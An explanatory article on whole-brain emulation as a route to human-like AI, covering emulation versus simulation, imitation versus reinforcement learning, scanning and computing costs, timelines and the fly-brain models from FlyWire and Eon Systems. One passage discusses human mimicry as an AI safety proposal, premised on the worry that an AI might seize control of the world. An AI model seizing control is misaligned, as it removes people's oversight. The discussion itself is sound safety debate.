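# Whole-brain emulation as a route to human-like AI, and how an emulated person would behave compared with a task-focused agent

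## What are a whole-brain emulation and a task-focused agent?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way to make a machine that thinks and acts like a person. Engineers would scan one person's brain in great detail, build a computer model that runs the same internal processes, and connect the model to a real or virtual body. If the model were close enough to the original, it would behave much as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human, and the closest work so far has been on worms, fish larvae and flies.

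Most AI research instead builds task-focused agents, which are systems that learn to choose whichever actions earn the highest score on a given task, such as winning a board game or fixing a faulty program. Building one doesn't require copying a brain, and the agent may do the task in ways that no person would. An emulated person and a task-focused agent could pass the same test and still behave very differently outside it, which matters to anyone who hopes that a more human-like AI would also be safer.

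A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells, mostly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Signals pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. Each synapse can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and its effect can be strong or weak. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which others, and through how many synapses. The brain learns and remembers by changing its synapses and neurons, a process called plasticity, so a connectome shows the brain's connections only as they were at one moment.

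### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run software written for another by reproducing the other's low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applied the word to brains and distinguished an emulation, which mimics a system's internal causal dynamics, from a simulation, which mimics its outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adopts the distinction. It defines a simulation as matching a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

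Sandberg and Bostrom also put the idea in symbols. Let a system have an internal state x(t), a rule f that takes the present state and the input I to the next state, and a rule g that reads an output off the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the states of one system are translated into those of the other.

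If two systems behave alike in familiar conditions, that is weak evidence that they will behave alike in unfamiliar ones, unless they also work by the same mechanism. For example, a quartz clock counts the vibrations of a crystal and a pendulum clock counts the swings of a weight, yet the two agree when they sit on a shelf. On a rocking boat, the pendulum clock goes wrong and the quartz clock does not. A working copy of the pendulum clock, pendulum included, would go wrong in the same way as the original.

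Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a three-neuron system can be chaotic, which means that a tiny difference at the start of two runs grows into a large one. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and its behaviour stays within the range expected of the original. An emulated person might order soup on a day when the original would have ordered fish, but a choice out of character would count against the emulation.

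An emulation reproduces its target only "at a chosen level of detail". A program that emulates an old computer, for example, reproduces its memory and processor but ignores the currents in its circuits, because they make no difference to the software. Whether a brain has a comparable level at which modellers can stop, and where that level lies, is an open question; the candidates range from whole neurons down to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom take it as a working hypothesis that builders would need only a complete database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its states change from moment to moment. If that is right, people could build a working mind without understanding how it produces thought.

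### The diary

To show why the distinction matters, Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model (a program that learns to produce text by finding patterns in existing text) trained on one person's diary. It reproduces the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

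This is because a diary holds too little information to identify the brain that wrote it. Many different brains could have written the same few hundred pages. Better training on the same diary cannot recover the missing memory, although it might teach the model to admit ignorance more often. A richer record, such as decades of letters and video, would rule out more of these brains, but how many more is an empirical question.

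The example slightly overstates how accurate an emulation would be, since people often misremember their childhoods. A faithful emulation would misremember too, with the same confidence as the original. Its advantage over the diary model is that it would make the same mistakes as that person. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, compares today's AI to glass that imitates a diamond's sparkle, and compares only models that share the brain's physical make-up to laboratory-grown diamonds.

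### What counts as a brain emulation

Many computer models borrow something from brains, so the field needs a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation rather than only a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a website that accompanies their survey, lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The right-hand column of the table below gives examples of models that fall short, taken from the survey's grading scales.

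| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Approximately all the brain's neurons | A small circuit, or a single brain area |
| Wiring | An accurate connectome, down to the synapse | Random connections, or connections that follow statistical rules |
| Cell types | A diversity of types | One type of neuron throughout |
| Neuron model | At least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit that builds up charge and fires | The simpler units of ordinary artificial neural networks, which do not spike |
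| Timing | The timescale of individual spikes | Steps of hundreds of milliseconds or more |

"Approximately all" can still leave out billions of neurons. The survey's threshold for a "whole brain" model is at least 90% of the neurons, while the website's is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a model could omit up to 8.6 billion under the first threshold and 4.3 billion under the second. Which neurons are missing presumably matters too, since losing one small region that governs sleep or fear could change a person more than losing neurons evenly across the brain.

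The website's list also omits plasticity and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how neurons respond, although both are among the survey's criteria for grading models. A model could therefore meet all five requirements and never form a lasting new memory. That may be acceptable in a study of how a fly grooms itself, but an emulated person with this limitation would have serious trouble keeping a job or a friendship.

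A model that meets the requirements is only a candidate emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match the living brain. Researchers can check the model against recordings of neural activity that they held back while building it, or they can give it a body and compare its movements with the animal's. A model with every neuron and synapse in place could still have the wrong synapse strengths and only twitch. A good simulation might well predict behaviour in ordinary conditions better than such an emulation. The claim that an emulated person would act like the original applies only to faithful emulations, and so does any forecast of how emulated people would behave.

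### Policies, rewards and two kinds of learning

In machine learning, from which the vocabulary for task-focused agents comes, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. For example, a thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. A policy can involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs with one weak hand in ten. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the word to demonstrators as well as to the machines that imitate them. In that broad sense, even though no one wrote it down, an emulated person has a policy too.

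A reward is the number that training pushes an agent to increase. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The chess program plays many games, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. In imitation learning, a system learns to act as a demonstrator, usually a human, would act in the same situation. A driving program, for example, trains on recordings of human drivers until it steers as they did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two methods by their feedback. A human expert may give positive rewards for good actions and negative ones for bad, or may show the agent how to do the task, in which case the agent learns from the difference between its behaviour and the demonstration.

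A small invented case shows how far apart the two can end up. A courier can reach the depot in 10 minutes by the main road or in 11 by a side street. On 70% of mornings she takes the main road, and on the others she takes the side street, because she likes the bakery there. Let p be the probability that a policy picks the main road, and let the reward be minus the number of minutes. The expected reward is then

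−10p − 11(1 − p) = p − 11

which is highest when p = 1. Reinforcement learning, if it works perfectly, yields an agent that takes the main road every morning. Perfect imitation yields p = 0.7 and a journey that is 0.3 minutes longer on average. The courier's fondness for the bakery survives in the imitator as a habit, even if nobody told the designers about the bakery. The reward has no term for it, so it leaves no trace in the other agent.

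### Three ways to get a machine that acts

An engineer can build a machine that acts by copying a brain, training the machine on human behaviour, or training it to maximise a score.

Copying a person's brain should produce a human-like agent because habits, fears, loyalties and blind spots all come from processes in the brain, and a faithful copy has those processes whether or not anybody has listed them. This assumes the copy has a tolerable body and surroundings, since nobody behaves normally without them. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like ours might be easier to align with human values.

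An imitation-based agent aims to act as a human would. In *Imitation-based agent*, Yudkowsky contrasts a standard agent, which observes, predicts and acts, with one that outputs the closest match it can find to what a reference human would do. Any action the human would not have taken counts as an error, however useful it might be. But the agent resembles the human only in the way a simulation does, and it has the same weakness as the diary in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Cohen and colleagues point out that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. They judge an imitator by whether events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. Some proposals fall between imitation and copying. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay, proposes careful imitation of a human as a way to get something close to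 an upload, the informal name for a brain emulation.

Training on a score gives no such reason to expect a human-like agent. The agent will resemble a person where acting like one raises its score, and any other resemblance will be due to chance. Brains also learn from something like reward, and neuroscientists use reinforcement learning to model part of what brains do. But an emulation would copy the results of a lifetime of such learning, along with everything that evolution and upbringing supplied, without a designer having to reduce it all to a number. The distinction is less clear in current practice, because developers often train a language model first on human writing and then on rewards, and both shape the resulting agent.

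Human mimicry is the proposal to make AI safe by having it do what a human would do in its place. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes such a system as a "copycat" that predicts its user's action and then takes it. The hope is that a good enough copycat would never seize control of the world, because the person it copies would not. Christiano goes on to question this idea, while Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

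## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

To emulate a particular person, engineers would need a map of that person's brain and rules for how its parts respond to signals and change over time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, calls mapping the brain "scanning" and working out the rules "functionalization". An emulation would need both, because the map alone would be static and the rules alone would describe how neurons work in general, not how a particular person's brain works.

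The map would have to cover 86 billion neurons and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. The most precise count they cite, 164 trillion synapses give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The memo uses 170 trillion for the whole brain, which is probably low. If the true number is higher, its estimates of storage and computing rise roughly in proportion.

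### What would count as success

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom set out nine success criteria, ranging from an inventory of the brain's parts to a copy that counts as the same person.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
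| 2 | Brain database | A match between every object in the scan and an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but no particular person's |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
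| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human social role and be accepted in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 1 to 5 because they consider the rest poorly understood and hard to test. For predicting behaviour, though, the social role an emulation can fill matters a great deal. In the easiest case, it does all the tasks of some job that normally needs a human. In the hardest, people who know the original person well can't tell whether that person or the emulation is answering them. A generic emulation might learn to run a shop, but only an individual emulation could take over a particular shopkeeper's business, with its regular customers and old grudges.

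### Preserving, slicing and imaging the brain

Ideally, researchers would start while the person was alive by recording what each neuron does. In animals, they use such recordings to tune their models and then check them. In people, they can record very little. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers lowered probes into the brains of eight patients during surgery and recorded at most about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude in their survey that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. A human emulation would therefore have to rely mostly on what researchers can learn from dead tissue.

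After the person's death, technicians would treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into sections tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. A brain 167 millimetres long, cut from front to back every 30 nanometres, would give about 5.6 million sections. Slicing destroys the brain, so if the team later found that it had failed to record some important molecule, it could not repeat the scan. The memo recommends scanning and emulating at least one whole mouse brain first, and perhaps many.

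The images have to be very sharp. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30. Researchers who map connectomes therefore want each point in the image to cover only 10 to 20 nanometres. The best scans of living human brains have a resolution of about half a millimetre, which is tens of thousands of times too coarse.

Electron microscopy, which forms images with beams of electrons, is easily sharp enough and has produced nearly all existing synapse-level connectomes, but it is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a human scan would take 30,000 electron microscopes about ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years. The memo's estimate, based on the speed of today's fastest machines, is 190,000 microscope-years at a cost of around $100 billion. The two figures agree fairly well for such rough estimates. Electron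 microscopes also show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, so two different receptors, the proteins with which a neuron detects chemical signals, look the same.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which expands the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original size in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details much closer than 200 nanometres, but in tissue swollen twentyfold, that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original brain. Technicians can also add fluorescent labels to four to six kinds of protein at a time, to show which receptors are at which synapses.

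So far, expansion microscopy is slower still. The most advanced version took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, a rate that would take about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. The memo's more optimistic estimate is 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but it depends on combining this method with faster microscopes that can't yet resolve fine enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain, and that uneven swelling remains a problem. Electron microscopy has the better record, but expansion microscopy looks more promising because it can also capture the chemistry that a model needs.

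### Tracing the neurons

Software then has to follow every neuron through the stack of images and find its synapses. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge several neurons into one. A single false merge can make two cells that never touched appear connected. People have to find and correct these errors, a job called proofreading.

In 2024, researchers published images of the largest human brain sample so far, about one cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The sample was less than a millionth of a brain, but the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them. The original release included only 104 proofread cells, and expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take about 300 billion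 hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

Schons, the survey's project lead, reports in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a tracing program from Google Research cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Even if the program did as well on human tissue, proofreading a whole brain would still take nearly two million people working for a year. Another way to reduce proofreading is to give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that the software can tell neighbours apart more easily.

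The cost per neuron has also fallen a long way. Adjusted for inflation, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100. But at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that for a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the cost would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to about one cent per neuron. The $100 figure is for small neurons with simple shapes. In rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

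Most of the images could be deleted once the tracing was finished. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 million petabytes. According to the memo, the finished wiring diagram would need only about two petabytes, at 100 bits per synapse.

### How much detail does the model need?

Besides the connectome, the model needs a way to calculate what each neuron does with its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone could attempt this.

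| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, connected as in a typical human brain |
| 3 | Analog network population model | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
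| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in the different parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
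| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

A modeller can stop at one of these levels if a simple summary captures how the finer detail below affects it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, physicists can predict the behaviour of a laser beam without following each atom. They can't do the same for a turbulent river, where tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If brains are like the river at every practical level of detail, whole-brain emulation won't work.

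An informal poll of experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The group was small, and nobody has settled the question since. According to the roadmap, one participant, John Fiala, thought level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture what makes one brain different from another, and that a full account would probably need level 6 or finer.

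A more detailed model requires more data from the scan. To model neurotransmitters, researchers need to know which receptors each synapse has, and electron microscopes don't show that. For small animals, researchers can fill some of the gaps by adjusting the model until it matches recordings of living neurons. For a human brain, they would have to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how these features relate to a neuron's behavior in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the results to larger brains.

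### Plasticity

Changes in the brain are harder to model than its moment-to-moment activity. Neuroscientists have spent decades testing equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds. Over a few seconds, recent activity can briefly strengthen or weaken a synapse. Over minutes to hours, the synapse can change more permanently, and over days to weeks, new synapses form and old ones disappear. The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it involves and the less neuroscientists know about it.

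Most existing models therefore leave out lasting change and keep synapse strengths fixed. The memo suggests that a human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't learn.

Part of the problem is measurement. To work out the rules of learning, researchers would like to watch the same synapses in a living brain for days, in fine detail. The microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so each brain gives only one snapshot. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but not under the conditions of a living brain. Their models of plasticity match what happens when they stimulate neurons in particular ways in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether these models hold for a brain's everyday activity.

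Researchers could grow huge numbers of neurons, stimulate them in different ways, and stop each experiment at a chosen moment to see what had changed. The memo estimates the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, but leaves open how many would be enough. Researchers might have to do most of this only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their rules of learning.

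If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulated person might still be coherent. The memo compares the likely result to the effects of long-term drug use, where the person is recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality have changed. Antidepressants can change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of new memories. By contrast, some patients can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue.

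This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate plasticity. Benzodiazepines, for example, also change how neurons respond from moment to moment, so their effects on a person aren't purely effects on learning. A better reason to worry is that errors in learning add up. If a model strengthened the synapses behind one fear by 0.1% a day more than the real brain would, after a year they would be 1.001³⁶⁵, or about 1.44, times as strong as they should be. A test that lasted an afternoon would miss the error. Real brains have processes that keep synapses from drifting too far, but the modellers would have to get those right as well.

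### Running the model

The computing needs depend heavily on the level of detail. The memo takes as its main case a model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments, roughly level 5 in the roadmap. Using data from the 2025 survey, it multiplies out the cost of running a human brain in real time:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 0.3 × 10¹⁸
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 13.6 × 10¹⁸

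The total is about 14 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, nearly all of it for synapses. Schons gives a similar figure of about 10 × 10¹⁸. Treating each neuron as a single point would reduce the computation needed roughly 100-fold, by the memo's estimate, while a more detailed model would increase it enormously. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, concluded that emulation would probably never be feasible if it took more than about 10³³ operations per second, which is roughly what a protein-level model would need.

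The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, and that its central case of 20,000 would cost about $40,000 an hour to rent. It assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which greatly reduces the computation because most neurons fire only a few times a second. Memory then becomes the limit. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a model of 3.5 petabytes needs about 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000.

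These numbers are rough. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did many of the memo's calculations and wrote most of the appendices that contain the details. The numbers do roughly match the survey, however. Zanichelli and colleagues give 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for a mouse. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or about 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. Schons arrives at 20,000 chips. The three estimates aren't independent, since all draw on the same survey, but the arithmetic is sound.

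The assumptions are less secure. The survey's figures leave out long-term plasticity. The memo includes it, but cuts its estimate from 40,000 chips to 20,000 only by deleting many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a brain model would behave the same without them. But newer chips have more memory. The survey's range would fit on about 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra.

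Speed is another difficulty, because spikes have to travel between thousands of chips almost instantly. In the closest attempt at a human-scale run, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number in the memo, and the researchers estimated its wiring from brain scans too coarse to show individual cells. In one test it reproduced some of the large-scale activity in those scans, though the researchers had already adjusted the model to match such scans. The run showed that computers can handle a network of this size, but it didn't emulate anyone's brain.

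### When might it happen?

Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts. By 2019, no simulation met the roadmap's standard.

Schons expects accurate emulations of very small brains, such as those of flies or fish larvae, within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the date for a human could be off by 20 to 50 years. The field would also have to raise that money, and fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation.

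Another date that people often repeat is 2064. It comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper, and it is the result of a model, not a survey of experts. He generated 100,000 possible futures in which emulation arrived once computers, scanning and neuroscience were all good enough:

T = max(T_computers, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Among the futures where emulation arrived at all, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. With a different set of data on computer prices, the median moved to 2059. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg says the inputs were largely his own guesses and that readers should be very skeptical of the results.

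The model is also out of date in one important way. In 56% of its simulated futures, computers were the last requirement to be met, but Schons now sees a shortage of biological data as the main obstacle. Without the wait for computers, the model's dates would be earlier. However, Sandberg had very little evidence for his guess about how long the neuroscience would take, and work on plasticity alone could take up the time saved.

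According to the memo, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will come first, probably within five to ten years. Even with very capable AI to help, it would then take an estimated 3 to 12 months to work out the rules for neurons, 2 to 4 months to test them on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human, for a total of 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. AI could speed up the tracing and the design of experiments, but neurons would still take one to three months to mature in a dish. Schons makes a similar point about his own forecast, noting that much of the work involves handling tissue and that faster computers don't speed up chemistry.

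The memo's claim that more or less everyone who has thought about the question expects AGI to come before brain emulation is too strong. The economist Robin Hanson argued in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that emulations would probably come before other kinds of human-level AI, because he expected progress on those to be slow. He wrote before large language models, whose progress has weakened his case considerably. A long halt in AI development or a very large increase in spending on brain research could still put emulation first.

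Neither order would necessarily produce a copy of a particular person soon. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine many brains to get enough data. He therefore forecasts something like level 4 of the roadmap's success criteria for the late 2040s. An emulation that the shopkeeper's regular customers would recognize would come later.

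## What have emulations of animal brains shown?

The most advanced brain models are of fruit flies, worms and zebrafish larvae, because their brains are small enough for researchers to map or record almost completely. Each model combines measurements from real animals with parts that engineers assumed, tuned or trained. When a virtual fly walks towards food, either the copied wiring or a ready-made walking program may be producing the walk. The behaviour supports the case for brain emulation only to the extent that the wiring produces it.

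### A model of the fly's brain

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of this map into a working model of 127,400 neurons.

They used one of the simplest kinds of spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming spikes push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage then leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Two equations describe this for each neuron i:

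dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ is the combined push from recent inputs. The push fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ), and the voltage follows it more slowly, over about 20 (T). The threshold is −45 millivolts. When another neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps by

w = ±0.275 millivolts × the number of synapses from j to i

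with a plus sign if j excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. For example, a spike that arrives through 20 synapses adds 5.5 millivolts to gᵢ. Because the push fades so quickly, the voltage itself rises by less than 1 millivolt. The neuron needs a rise of 7 to fire, so many inputs usually have to arrive close together.

Only some of these ingredients are measurements of the fly whose brain the consortium mapped.

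| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The connectome of one fly |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Software predictions from images of its synapses |
| Resting voltage, threshold and timing | Earlier fly experiments and models, with the same values for every neuron |
| The effect of a single synapse | One number, tuned for the whole brain |
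| Activity without any input | Assumed to be zero |

When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 200 times a second, 455 neurons in the model became active. One of them was MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the tube a fly eats through. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, so the activity in the model had followed a complete path from a sensation to the start of a movement.

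That result was partly built into the model, because the team had chosen the 0.275 figure so that sugar would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. But MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths, and in only 1 of 100 when the team randomly shuffled them. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because the model was tuned to it. Still, it shows that the response depends on which connections are strong, not only on having a large enough network.

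The better evidence comes from predictions that Shiu and colleagues then tested in live flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off with a laser. In the model, a little-understood group of taste neurons called Ir94e made MN9 less active. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mild salt. When the team switched them on, the flies extended their proboscises less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

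The researchers also tested the model on grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae with its front legs. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate this neuron, though one might expect both groups to activate it from the counts alone. Recordings from live flies matched the prediction.

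### What the accuracy figure measures

In their paper, Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% held. Futurism reported that the model predicted the fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the paper doesn't give that figure as an overall accuracy. The 95% figure also appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which carries the announcement by Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu now leads engineering.

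Most of the 164 probably come from one test of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The team switched on each type, in the model and in live flies, to see whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be where the figure came from.

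Only 14 of the 106 types made the proboscis extend, so answering "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. The model is more useful than that comparison suggests, because it correctly identified 10 of the 14 with only one false positive. Excluding this test lowers its accuracy to 84%. All of the predictions concern how particular neurons take part in feeding or grooming, and each simulation lasts one second, so the results don't show how closely the model would match a fly's behaviour over several hours.

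Some of the model's mistakes have plausible explanations. A neuron type called Usnea matters for feeding in live flies but has no important role in the model. This may be because the model leaves out neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals between cells. When the team disabled a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model also fails with some inhibitory neurons, because every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

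Models built from simple spiking neurons and a good wiring diagram capture a surprising amount about a few fast, inborn responses. This gives some support to the hope that modellers can stop at the spiking neural network, level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail. Usnea suggests that this level isn't always enough, even for a fly.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. The company said that the emulated brain's own circuits drove several distinct behaviours. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

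Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from the same week, gives a more modest account. The team had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two take turns in steps of 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switch on the matching sensory neurons.
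2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a small set of output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as "turn", "go faster" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the output neurons the program reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. A real fly has over 1,000 of them, but Eon's program uses only a few, which Eon compares to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

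Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs, and engineers had already trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's system doesn't simulate these neurons. The video also shows activity in the fly's visual system, but Eon calls this somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

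Preserving Hope's newsletter article *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. That is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, but the brain model still has some value because its pathways for triggering feeding and grooming had already passed tests in live flies. Eon added a body whose movements change the brain model's sensory input, but its demonstration didn't test whether the model responds to those changes as a fly's brain would.

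Outsiders could check only part of the work. At the time, Eon had released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new link between brain and body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The combined system still had no peer-reviewed paper by mid-October, according to Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), a Russian-language overview. Shiu told the magazine The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

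### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk can prove little. They connected a virtual fly to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. The team used reinforcement learning to train a small network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. They called the combination the "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with parts from several animals.

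The joints moved realistically and the six legs worked together, but the result showed nothing about how a worm or a fly controls its body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests that anyone making such a demonstration swap in a randomly connected network and see whether it produces the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, another neuroscientist, thinks any random network might produce walking if attached to the body the way Eon did it. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning for the connection, whereas Eon's post describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. On either account, the leg movements didn't come from the connectome.

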